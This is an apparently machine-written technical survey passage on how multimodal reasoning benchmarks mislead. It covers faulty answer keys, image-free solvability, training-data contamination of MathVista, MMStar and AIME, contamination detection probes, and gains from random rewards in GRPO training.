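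Training without images can also help on questions that need the picture. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on Geometry3K and, in one condition, replaced every training image with a plain gray canvas. When tested with real images, the gray-trained model gained 12.5 points over the base model, about half of the 23.8 points gained by training with real images. The share was 78% for the 7B model. When tested without images, the gray-trained 3B model gained only 3.2 points, so questions solvable without the image explain little of its improvement.

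The 3B model may have become better at reasoning from what it reads in a diagram, or at giving answers in the expected format. Answer format alone cannot explain the improvement, because the gray-trained model still recovers about half of the gain on the 497 questions where the base model already gave a readable answer.

A model's benchmark score can also rise while its perception gets worse. In *VOLD* (2025), text-only training raised a Qwen2.5-VL model's MMMU-Pro score from 27.1 to 32.0. On MMStar, a general visual benchmark, the model's reasoning score rose from 53.5 to 55.9, but its perception score fell from 58.4 to 54.4. A comparison model trained with images showed the same pattern, so the loss is not specific to text-only training.

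### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

Wrong keys usually shrink a gain. Suppose that a share e of four-option items has the wrong key. On these items, a model that knows the answer gets no mark, while one that guesses still gets a mark a quarter of the time. A true gain g then appears as

observed gain = (1 − e) × 0.75g − e × 0.25g = (0.75 − e) × g

With 5% wrong keys, a true gain of 10 points appears as 7.

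This calculation assumes that wrong keys are spread evenly over the items, but they are more common among the items that models fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) cites earlier work showing this for images that all models get wrong. DatBench used the same idea to find faulty items. It gave GPT-5.2 the items that all 27 models failed, along with the answer key, and discarded an item if GPT-5.2 found the key wrong, the question ambiguous or the image too coarse.

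| Benchmark | Items | Failed by all 27 models | Discarded as faulty | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 1,000 | 59 | 48 | 4.8% |
| MathVerse (run with reasoning) | 3,940 | 608 | 234 | 5.9% |
| MathVision | 3,040 | 512 | 220 | 7.2% |
| LogicVista | 448 | 8 | 2 | 0.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3% |

If a few percent of a benchmark's items are faulty, they can be a large part of the remaining room for improvement. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the 27 models, fails 318 MathVista items based on Alibaba's score of 68.2%. The 48 discarded items are 15% of its failures.

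The error rates could be too high or too low. GPT-5.2 was instructed to reject an item when in doubt, so it probably discarded some valid hard ones. But the search misses every faulty item on which at least one model happened to match the key. This may explain LogicVista's low error rate, since 27 independent guessers would all miss the keyed option on only 0.04% of four-option items.

MMMU-Pro's high figure may have the opposite cause. All 27 models failed the same half of its items, whereas if they had all guessed randomly among ten options, only about 6% would have remained unsolved. This is most likely because the team had removed the options before this step, and some questions became ambiguous without them.

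In DatBench, spatial reasoning has the highest rate of any group, at 42%, and the rate for the worst single dataset, which contains surveillance scenes, is 49.8%. Many of the items counted in these rates are ambiguous or show details too small to make out, so not all of them are mislabeled.

There is limited evidence on how much correcting answer keys changes scores. *SAFIRE* (2026), a benchmark about fire and smoke, reports errors in 12.9% of 2,800 manually checked items. Models score 1.3 to 5.4 points higher on the corrected items than on the full benchmark, and their ranking stays broadly the same. The two sets contain different items, so not all of this difference comes from the corrections.

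### The MMStar audit

MMStar consists of 1,500 four-option items selected to require the image. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested this by running InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano with and without the images. On 303 items (20.2%), the three models' average accuracy was the same in both runs.

Many such ties occur by chance. If a single model is right on 60% of items with images and 30% without, and the two results are independent, it would be right both times on 18% of items and wrong both times on 28%, so it would show no gain from the image on 46% of items. Averaging three models makes exact ties less common but does not eliminate them.

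To calculate the share of ties expected by chance for their three models, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the blind results across items, using the same shuffle for every model. This keeps each model's blind accuracy and the agreement between models but breaks the link between the two runs on the same item. Over 999 shuffles, the average share of ties was 17.0%, and no shuffle reached the observed 20.2%. The excess of 3.2 points, about 48 items, is therefore unlikely to be chance. It was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), where knowledge can most easily replace the picture.

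The 303 items are not all blind-solvable. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of them, and all three were right without the image on only 26. The audit may also miss some blind-solvable items, because gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions in the blind run. The excess also depends on the models, rising to 7.7 points when gpt-5-nano is left out.

The audit also found 134 items (8.9%) that may have wrong keys, because all the readable answers agreed on a different option. These items are worth checking, but the agreement does not prove their keys wrong, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling. Similar training data or a misleading detail in the picture could lead all three to the same error. The 134 items are most common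 in the perception categories, where small models may misread the image, and only human reviewers can tell such misreadings from faulty keys.

### Comparing cleaned scores with older ones

Cleaning a benchmark makes it a better test, but it can also change the measured gap between models. On the original items in DatBench's mathematics group, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking leads the Instruct version by 2.8 points (47.5 against 44.7). On the cleaned items, it leads by 6.2 points (37.4 against 31.2). On a smaller subset, chosen mainly for its power to separate strong models from weak ones, it leads by 7.4 points. A 6-point gain on cleaned items therefore does not necessarily indicate a better method than a 3-point gain on the originals.

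Cleaning can also reverse a ranking. In the general group, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 8.3 points higher than the 7B version on the original items but 2.3 points lower on the cleaned ones.

Even cleaned scores may not be comparable if the filter depends on the models being compared. Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which removes every item that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. For GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, this leaves 428 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro items. GPT-5.1 leads Gemini-2.5-Pro by 8.0 points on the full benchmark but trails it by 1.1 points on the remaining items. That difference is about five items, which is too few to show which model is better. Adding a fourth model could remove more items and change all three scores again, and Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing the results with those of models that were not used in the cleaning.

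Correcting an answer key can favor the model used to find the errors. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised test on long documents, looked for errors among the questions that one system had answered confidently but that were marked wrong. Such corrections will tend to raise that system's score more than others'. The reviewers left about 95 disputed items unchanged because they could not prove the key wrong.

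If a benchmark gets a new answer key or drops some questions, evaluators can rescore saved answers without running the models again. But replacing multiple-choice questions with free-form ones requires a new run of every model in the comparison.

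## How test questions and images reach the training data

A benchmark with sound questions and a correct answer key can still give misleading scores if the model met its items during training. Data overlap means that the same or nearly the same question or image is in both the training data and the test. It becomes contamination when it can raise a score without better reasoning. Take a test item that shows a right triangle with sides labeled 6, 8 and x and asks "Find x." It can overlap with training data in four ways:

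- The training data contains the same diagram with the same question, so the model can memorize the answer.
- It contains the same diagram with a different question, such as one about the area. The model may learn what the diagram shows, but not this answer.
- It contains the same problem without the diagram, for example in a forum post that describes the triangle in words. Shared wording alone means little, because many geometry questions say only "Find x."
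- It contains other right triangles with other numbers, so that only the type of question is the same.

Overlap in question type is hard to separate from ordinary learning. A model trained on right-triangle problems does get better at them, but its gain on a benchmark full of them is weak evidence that it has improved on other problems.

### Web text and images in pretraining

Test questions and images can first enter the training data during pretraining, when a model learns from huge collections of web text and images. Many benchmarks are online, as are the textbooks and exams their items come from. Outsiders usually can't check what the pretraining data contains. Alibaba, for example, has not published it for Qwen2.5-VL.

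Researchers can run such a search on models with open training data, as *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) does for Olmo-3-7B, a text-only model. Its method turns passages into vectors, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It then compares every benchmark item with a 1% random sample of the pretraining data and with all the later training sets. For two programming benchmarks, language models judge the closest candidates, and a second judge checks whether the training passage supplies the algorithm that solves the test problem. The search can find reworded copies as well as exact ones. But a passage that occurs once in the pretraining data has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so an item without a match may still have a copy.

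Removing exact copies of test questions can still leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, and synthetic examples in the training data, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), which is also about text models. The paper argues that this could happen but doesn't measure it. The argument applies to visual problems too, since a worked solution can circulate without its picture.

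*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) compares benchmark images with a pretraining set of figures from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. It flags an image if its closest match in that set is nearer than a threshold derived from ordinary images. It flags images from SLAKE-En, a medical question-answering benchmark, 10 to 100 times as often as those from VQA-RAD, which serves as a clean reference from the same field. A flag doesn't prove that two images are the same, because medical scans resemble each other much more than ordinary photographs do. However, the low rate for VQA-RAD makes resemblance alone a less likely explanation.

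Overlap between a benchmark and the pretraining data can raise scores both before and after reasoning training. It changes the gain only if reasoning training makes the model better or worse at using memorized material. Overlap with the reasoning data affects only the trained model's score, so the gain includes its full effect.

### Instruction data built from academic datasets

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on instruction data, meaning questions and answers formatted as conversations. Much of the open instruction data comes from academic datasets, and so do some of the benchmarks.

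The clearest example is *MathVista*, which Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) built from 28 existing datasets and three new ones, taking at most 400 items from each, for a total of 6,141. They withheld the answers to 5,141 items to prevent contamination. The other 1,000 form the "testmini" split, intended for model development or for people with limited computing resources. Papers on multimodal reasoning models usually report scores on testmini, whose answers are public.

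Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues at Hugging Face looked for MathVista's items in common training data while building the model Idefics3 (*Building and better understanding vision-language models*, 2024). They found that at least 6.6% of the questions use images from the training sets of academic datasets that developers often include in supervised fine-tuning. In 2.2% of the questions, both the image and the question were identical or very similar to those in the training data. If these are among the 6.6%, the other 4.4% share only the image.

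Training data can also overlap with a benchmark in question type. At least 6.1% of MathVista's questions ask for the age gap between two people in a picture, and variants of this question are common in the academic dataset KVQA. Few models could answer such a question without training on similar ones, so a model trained on KVQA has an advantage on these items that has little to do with mathematics.

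Dataset names can hide such connections. The instruction data for Idefics3 includes 2,101 question-answer pairs under the name Inter-GPS, which is the title of the paper that introduced Geometry3K. Geometry3K's training split also has 2,101 problems, so the two are almost certainly the same data. Another part of the mixture, Geo170K, has 177,457 question-answer pairs for 9,067 images, or about 20 per image. It was built by using a language model to expand smaller academic datasets, and the rewritten questions are hard to trace by their wording.

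In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) made a later and much larger measurement, covering images only. They compared four open instruction collections with the images of 66 test sets and counted a training image as overlapping if its similarity to a test image was at least 0.95, where identical images score 1. The overlap rate was 2.15–3.05% in the three older collections and 1.02% in their own, FineVision.

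These percentages are not comparable with the 6.6% for MathVista because they are shares of training images, not of test questions. FineVision has the lowest rate but probably the most overlapping images. Its 1.02% of 17.3 million images is about 176,000, while the largest of the older collections, with 5.4 million images, has at most about 165,000 overlapping ones. However, many of these images could match the same few test images.

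Image matching can flag images that differ and miss ones that match. Wiedmann and colleagues show charts made from one template but with different numbers that score just above the threshold, and matching hand drawings that score just below it. Since a match doesn't prove contamination, they released FineVision with the flagged images still in it. When they retrained models without the flagged images, scores fell by 1.6 points for FineVision and 2.7–3.7 points for the other datasets.

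### Reasoning sets and benchmarks with common sources

The training sets for multimodal reasoning are much smaller, and a handful of them recur. In a typical recent case, *VC-OPD* (2026) trains on ViRL39K, a set of about 39,000 problems with geometric figures, charts, tables and documents, and reports scores on MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision. Other papers train on the geometry collections Geometry3K or GeoQA, or on data from the MM-Eureka project. According to *VIG* (Luo, Yi and colleagues, 2026), that project also produced MMK12, a test of school problems.

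| Dataset | Use in recent papers | Documented connections |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 2,101 items for training, about 300 for validation, 601 for testing | a source of MathVista; part of Idefics3's instruction data |
| GeoQA | training | its extended version, GeoQA+, is a source of MathVista |
| MathVista | testing, usually on the 1,000 testmini items | 28 older datasets, including Geometry3K, GeoQA+ and two further geometry collections, GEOS and UniGeo |
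| MM-Eureka data | training | same project as MMK12 |
| MMK12 | 2,000 items for testing | same project as the MM-Eureka data |
| ViRL39K | training | built partly from existing multimodal datasets |

A benchmark and a training set can draw on the same source without sharing items. At 400 items per source, Geometry3K can account for at most about 60 of the 1,000 items in MathVista's testmini set. Every model trained on Geometry3K has seen these items if Lu and colleagues sampled its training split, but has only practiced the same type of question if they sampled its test split. Laurençon and colleagues describe MathVista as derived from validation or test sets, which favors the second possibility. Yet they also found training images in it, possibly because different datasets, or different splits of one dataset, contain the same pictures.

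Some papers combine several training sets, which creates more possible overlaps with the benchmarks. In *Stable-MM-R1*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained on Geometry3K, part of the MM-Eureka data and ViRL39K, and tested on ten benchmarks, including MathVista. They first removed training questions whose wording closely matched a test question, and images that were visual duplicates of test images. They acknowledge that these filters can't rule out overlap in meaning.

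*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* checks ViRL39K directly by comparing hashes, short codes computed from images, between it and ten benchmarks, including MathVista and MMStar. It reports an overlap of 0% and concludes that there is no risk of contamination. The result makes it unlikely that ViRL39K contains many unaltered copies of test images. But the conclusion is too strong, because the check doesn't compare the questions and a redrawn diagram would normally get a different hash.

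Tracing each problem to its origin would show more clearly how much the datasets overlap. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) does this for text-only training sets, merging sources that appear under different names, such as two versions of the MATH dataset. The largest sources it lists are a collection of 342,217 Chinese school problems and one of 296,998 olympiad problems. Two training sets with different names can therefore contain many of the same problems. The table above shows that the visual datasets are also connected, but not how many items they share.

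Known connections between datasets do not predict gains very well. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on three datasets, including MMR1, which has about 7,000 visual mathematics problems of various types.

| Training set | Gain on MathVista | Gain on MathVerse | Gain on MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| GeoQA | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| MMR1 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 4.1 |

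Training on MMR1 produced a larger MathVista gain than training on Geometry3K or GeoQA, which suggests that shared geometry items weren't the main cause of the gains. A likely reason for the difference is that MathVista also has many charts and tables, which a geometry set doesn't prepare a model for. MMR1 may also share sources with MathVista. The choice of training set changed the MathVista gain by almost four points, with the same base model and algorithm.

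### Benchmarks used as training data

The most direct route is to train on a benchmark itself. Luo and colleagues trained models based on Qwen3-VL to reason more briefly and rely more on the image. They report 2,948 training examples, drawn from the testmini split of MathVista, the validation split of MMStar and the test split of LogicVista. These splits have 1,000, 1,500 and 448 items, which also add up to 2,948, so the models apparently trained on every item in them.

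Luo and colleagues disclose this and report no scores on the three benchmarks. They tested on seven others, and the rival methods that involve RL used the same training data, so the comparison between those methods is fair in this respect. Their 8B model averages 64.9 on the six main tests, 2.0 points above plain GRPO (62.9).

If someone else evaluates these models on MathVista, MMStar or LogicVista, the scores would partly measure memory of the training items. If a later paper compares its own method with one of these models, the method will look worse than it is. If the paper uses one as its base model, the starting score will be too high and the measured gain probably too small. Training a new model on the same mixture would inflate that model's score instead. MathVista and LogicVista are both in many standard suites, so the effect would also distort the suite averages.

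One of the seven remaining tests may also be affected. Luo and colleagues evaluate on the 601 test items of Geometry3K, which is a source of MathVista. If MathVista's geometry items came from that test split, up to about 60 of the 601 could have been in the training data. The 8B model scored 6.3 points higher than the base model on this test, a gain of about 38 items. This doesn't show that memorization caused the gain, but ruling it out would require a search for the shared items. The comparison with GRPO is less affected, since both models trained on the same items.

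Developers may train on benchmarks because the items are difficult and a program can check the answers. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* gives a separate label, "test_leak," to text datasets that began as evaluation benchmarks without an official training/test split. A researcher who trains on such a dataset has no agreed set of items to hold back for testing.

### Training on a benchmark's own training split

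Geometry3K has separate training and test splits, and *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of training on one and testing on the other. This is legitimate as long as the splits share no items and the paper states what data it used for training. The score then measures how well a model solves new problems after training on others from the same collection.

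Such a gain is called in-domain, and it can reflect more than better reasoning, because the model also learns how the collection's diagrams are drawn, how its questions are worded and what form its answers take. Laurençon and colleagues give an example from VQA-v2, where answers should be one or two words long. Two leading models of the time, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, scored 77.2 and 77.8. Moondream2, which has only 1.9 billion parameters but was trained on some of VQA-v2, scored 79.4 because it had learned the expected answer format, not because it was more capable.

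Training on Geometry3K can raise accuracy on its test split even without the correct images, as the training with gray images already suggested. Zhang and colleagues replaced each training image with a random one from the dataset, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B still became more accurate on the normal test split. Familiarity with the dataset could explain part of such a gain.

Song and colleagues directly compared in-domain gains with other gains by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B with five RL methods, once on Geometry3K and once on ViRL39K. The methods were GRPO, DAPO, PAPO, VPPO (which gives more weight to tokens that depend on the image) and their own method, PIVOT. The table shows the accuracy on two tests.

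| Method | Geometry3K test, after training on Geometry3K | Geometry3K test, after training on ViRL39K | MMK12, after training on Geometry3K | MMK12, after training on ViRL39K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.95 | 19.22 | 36.47 | 36.47 |
| GRPO | 35.88 | 30.99 | 40.57 | 58.18 |
| DAPO | 41.60 | 36.29 | 40.53 | 62.11 |
| PAPO | 43.68 | 37.44 | 40.92 | 62.57 |
| VPPO | 43.16 | 36.04 | 42.14 | 62.26 |
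| PIVOT | 43.07 | 37.73 | 43.05 | 61.96 |

With every method, models scored 5 to 7 points higher on Geometry3K's own test after training on Geometry3K than after training on ViRL39K, even though ViRL39K is about 18 times as large. Training on ViRL39K also used more examples, about 78,000 in two passes compared with 32,000 in fifteen passes over Geometry3K. On MMK12, training on ViRL39K gave scores 18 to 22 points higher. The choice of training data therefore affects MMK12 scores far more than the choice among the four best methods, which are within 3 points of each other. It also changes how the methods rank on MMK12, with PIVOT first after training on Geometry3K but fourth of five after training on ViRL39K.

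Switching PIVOT's training data from Geometry3K to ViRL39K raised its score by 19 points on MMK12, but by only 5 to 12 points on MathVista, MathVerse, We-Math, LogicVista and object counting. ViRL39K may contain more problems like those in MMK12, or the two sets may share some sources or even items. The scores are consistent with all of these explanations. A test can therefore be close to in-domain even if its name differs from that of the training set.

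Choosing between versions of a method by their in-domain scores can also select one that does worse on average. One simplified version of PIVOT scored 44.57 on the in-domain test, Geometry3K, 1.5 points above the full method, but its average over all eight tests was 2.1 points lower. That version leaves out the part that credits a token for its effect on later visual reasoning. Song and colleagues give this part as one reason the full method scores lower on Geometry3K but higher elsewhere.

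## How contamination is detected and how much of a gain it explains

Known connections between datasets show where contamination is possible, but not whether a model has memorized any test items. To find out, researchers either search the training data for the items or look for signs of memorization in the model's answers.

### Searching the training data

All searches for overlap need access to the training data. Matching runs of words misses paraphrases. Image hashes can tolerate resizing and recompression but usually miss redrawn diagrams. Embeddings, the vectors used to find similar passages or pictures, can catch some paraphrases and redrawn diagrams, but someone has to check the matches.

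Even when a benchmark is known to be in the training data, the overlap may not raise a model's score. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) mixed RealWorldQA, a benchmark about everyday scenes, into the 665,000 examples on which they trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. After one pass through the data, the model scored 51.8% on 440 of the benchmark's questions, while the ordinary version scored 52.1%.

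### Completing a question from its first part

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether text-only models could reproduce the rest of a mathematics problem word for word from its first part. One problem in MATH-500 asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given the first 40% of the text, which stops before 2^24 appears, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B continued with an unrelated question about divisors.

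The table shows the percentage of problems that each of three models completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text. AMC and AIME are American school competitions.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

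Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only the first 60% of each problem's text. This is hard to explain without memorization, especially since the effect disappears on problems published after the model. However, some endings are easy to guess when most of the text is visible. Even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems when given 80% of the text.

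Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found the same pattern in a newer model. Given 80% of the text of each problem, Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58.2% of MATH-500 problems correctly but none from AIME 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions used as a control, the Qwen model completed 19.4% of the questions exactly and a Llama model 19.9%, so Qwen's results on MATH-500 don't come from a general ability to complete questions. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can miss overlap in meaning. It also works only if the wording identifies the problem, which it often doesn't for geometry questions with a diagram.

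Probes for memorized wording also did badly when tested on vision-language models. Park and colleagues trained models on benchmark items and then applied three such probes. One hides the answer options and checks whether the model can reproduce them. LLaVA's score on this probe should have risen after three passes over the MMStar test items, but it fell from 14.5% to 2.9%, possibly because a model trained to pick an option gets worse at writing the options out.

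### Shuffling options and hiding words

In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) developed two early contamination tests for vision-language models, both of which leave the image intact. For multiple-choice items, they moved the correct option to another position and compared accuracy before and after. A model that had memorized "B" as the answer should do worse after the move. For pictures with captions, they hid key words in the caption and asked the model to fill them in, then repeated this with a version of the caption translated into Chinese and back. A model that remembered the original wording should do worse on the translated version.

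One validation of the shuffling test added 1,340 test items from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, to LLaVA's training data. Three models trained this way, with the items at different places in the data, averaged 70.4%, compared with 61.4% for a clean model trained without them. After the answer options were shuffled, the contaminated models averaged 67.4% and the clean model scored 61.5%. The drop in accuracy revealed the contamination, but shuffling removed only about a third of the inflation, presumably because the models had also learned which answer was correct, regardless of its position.

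The team then tested twelve released models and reported contamination in both open and proprietary ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the clearest result on multiple-choice items, with a loss of 5.3 points on 2,000 ScienceQA training items. Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. The paper counts a drop of 0.2 points as minor leakage, but that is only three of the 1,340 test items. Models can also change many answers for reasons unrelated to memory. After shuffling, LLaVA switched from right to wrong answers on 10.5% of the test items, yet its overall accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

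In another experiment, Song, Lai and colleagues removed the images from MMStar, gave the questions to the language models inside several vision-language models, and allowed them to answer "I don't know." They took correct answers as a sign that the benchmark's text was in the pretraining data. The highest score was 25.6%, for LLaMA2-7B. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so this is weak evidence of memorization unless the model answered "I don't know" instead of guessing.

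### Changing the picture and the answer

Park and colleagues proposed a test in which memorized answers become wrong. Suppose a photo shows a speed limit sign and the correct option is 35. Their method proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a different option at random, such as 45, as the new correct answer.
2. GPT-4o writes a detailed description of a picture in which 45 would be correct.
3. An image generator draws this picture, guided by the outlines of the original.
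4. People remove any item that no longer has one clear answer.

This left 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 items and 495 of MMStar's 1,500. If a model scores lower on the altered items than on the originals, the method flags it as contaminated. The method requires neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

For validation, the team trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B directly on the benchmarks, using both standard fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The table shows some of the MMStar results.

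| Model | Passes over the test items | Original items | Altered items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, clean | 0 | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 1 | 52.5 | 44.2 | −8.3 |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 3 | 54.3 | 38.2 | −16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, clean | 0 | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, LoRA | 1 | 78.4 | 71.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, LoRA | 3 | 96.0 | 63.6 | −32.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, standard | 3 | 99.0 | 56.0 | −43.0 |

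The method flagged every contaminated model in the table and neither of the two clean ones. It also worked when the training data contained only paraphrases of the questions. Circular evaluation, which rotates the answer options, was less reliable. Under it, the clean LLaVA model's score fell by 11.7 points, but the score of the LoRA version trained for three passes did not fall.

The test's weak point is its threshold of zero. The altered items are much easier than the originals, and the clean models score 16 to 32 points higher on them, so a mildly contaminated model could lose most of this advantage and still pass. For example, the LLaVA model trained with RealWorldQA in its regular data scored only 1.8 points lower on the altered items, a difference of eight answers. Four released models, including GPT-4o, all passed the test, but Park and colleagues only assume that these models are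 clean.

The method also needs questions that depend on the image. Image generators still have trouble drawing text and complex geometry, so for mathematical diagrams, a program that redraws the figure with new numbers, as in DynaMath, would change the answer more reliably.

### What memorization does to a gain

A contaminated score is too high, but the gain calculated from it can be too high or too low. Suppose that a model has memorized a share c of the items. It answers a share m₀ of these correctly before the reasoning training and m₁ after it, and its accuracy on the other items rises by g. Then

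reported gain = (1 − c) × g + c × (m₁ − m₀)

Suppose a model has memorized 30% of the benchmark items (c = 30%) and training raises its accuracy on the rest by 10 points (g = 10). If it answers 90% of the memorized items correctly both before and after training, the reported gain is 7 points. If training raises accuracy on the memorized items from 40% to 90%, for example by making the model better at recalling the answers, the reported gain is 22 points.

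### Gains from random rewards

Some of the strongest evidence that training can bring out what a model has already learned comes from text-only models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. In an earlier version of the abstract, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from incorrect labels and 13.8 from rewards for answer format alone. Rewards like these often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

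Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. Wu and colleagues argue that the training helps Qwen retrieve memorized answers. Shao and colleagues instead point to "code reasoning," in which the model writes a program as part of its reasoning without running it. The share of answers with code reasoning rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards.

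Both explanations rely on clipping, a feature of GRPO that stops an update from pushing a token's probability too far from its old value. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes would otherwise cancel out on average, but this one-sided limit leaves a net upward push. The model therefore becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write, whether that is a memorized answer or a useful way of reasoning.

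To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, with separate runs for five-step and ten-step calculations. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave little or no improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

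This conclusion is too strong, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more ways than being new. They test long arithmetic, and the reward depended on how close the answer was because exact matches were too rare. The model was also less certain about its tokens, with probabilities typically around 0.5 on the ten-step problems. According to the clipping argument, random rewards should do little when the model is this uncertain, whether because the problems are new or because they are hard.

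*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the explanation based on existing abilities. Its training prompts consisted of random tokens and an instruction to solve the math problem, and rewards were assigned by coin toss. A version of OLMo-2 still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% accuracy on separate test problems. The results were very different without the instruction. The training may have taught the model to treat the input as a math problem and reason about it, but it contained no real problems, so it could not have taught the model any mathematics or reminded it of specific questions. The result shows that a large gain doesn't require memorized training questions, although it doesn't rule out memorized test answers.

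*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that random rewards can help without contamination. Its experiments use a training set drawn from AMC, AIME and other sources that Alibaba does not list among Qwen2.5-Math's training data. Their absence from the list is weak evidence that the problems were new to the model, since Wu and colleagues found that it could complete many AMC and AIME 2024 problems from memory. Even if the training set were clean, the test set could still be contaminated.

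An underestimated starting score can also explain part of the gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much higher without the standard chat template, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* among papers with questionable baselines. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, leaves the cause of the gains open because the studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping. It notes that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is consistent with memorization but could also reflect the difficulty of the newer problems.

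### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

Comparing a model's scores on an older and a newer edition of the same test can help detect contamination without access to the training data. A model released between the two editions may have memorized the first but not the second. But the editions need to be about equally difficult, and the newer one can still contain problems that resemble older ones.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) evaluated many text-only models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, averaging ten runs per model. The table shows gains calculated from its results.

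| Trained model and method | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR, RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero, RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, RL | Qwen2.5-7B | +10.7 | +4.3 |
| Open Reasoner Zero, RL | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |
| DeepScaleR, RL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
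| OpenThinker, SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 |
| s1.1, SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +6.7 | +13.7 |

The results for LIMR and Oat-Zero are consistent with contamination. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems when given 60% of their text, but none of the AIME 2025 problems. LIMR's 10-point gain amounts to three problems, so better recall of memorized problems could account for all of it.

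But the gain does not always shrink on the newer test. Open Reasoner Zero and DeepScaleR gained almost as much on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024, even though Open Reasoner Zero's starting model could also complete four of the older problems. Evidently, a model can have memorized some of a test and still improve on new problems by almost as much.

Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the weaker RL gains on AIME 2025 as overfitting, but they also describe AIME 2025 as more challenging. All the starting models in the table score lower on it than on AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, scores 20.7% on AIME 2024 and 8.7% on AIME 2025. The lower scores could come from harder problems or from memorization of the older ones. The SFT results show that large gains are possible on AIME 2025. But the SFT models learned from the worked solutions of stronger models, which may have prepared them better for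 difficult problems. Differences in topic could also matter, since each test has only 30 problems.

### Evidence from models that use images

No one seems to have directly repeated the random-reward experiments with vision-language models. The experiments are still relevant to these models because Alibaba built Qwen2.5-VL on a Qwen2.5 language model, which may have passed on memorized text problems.

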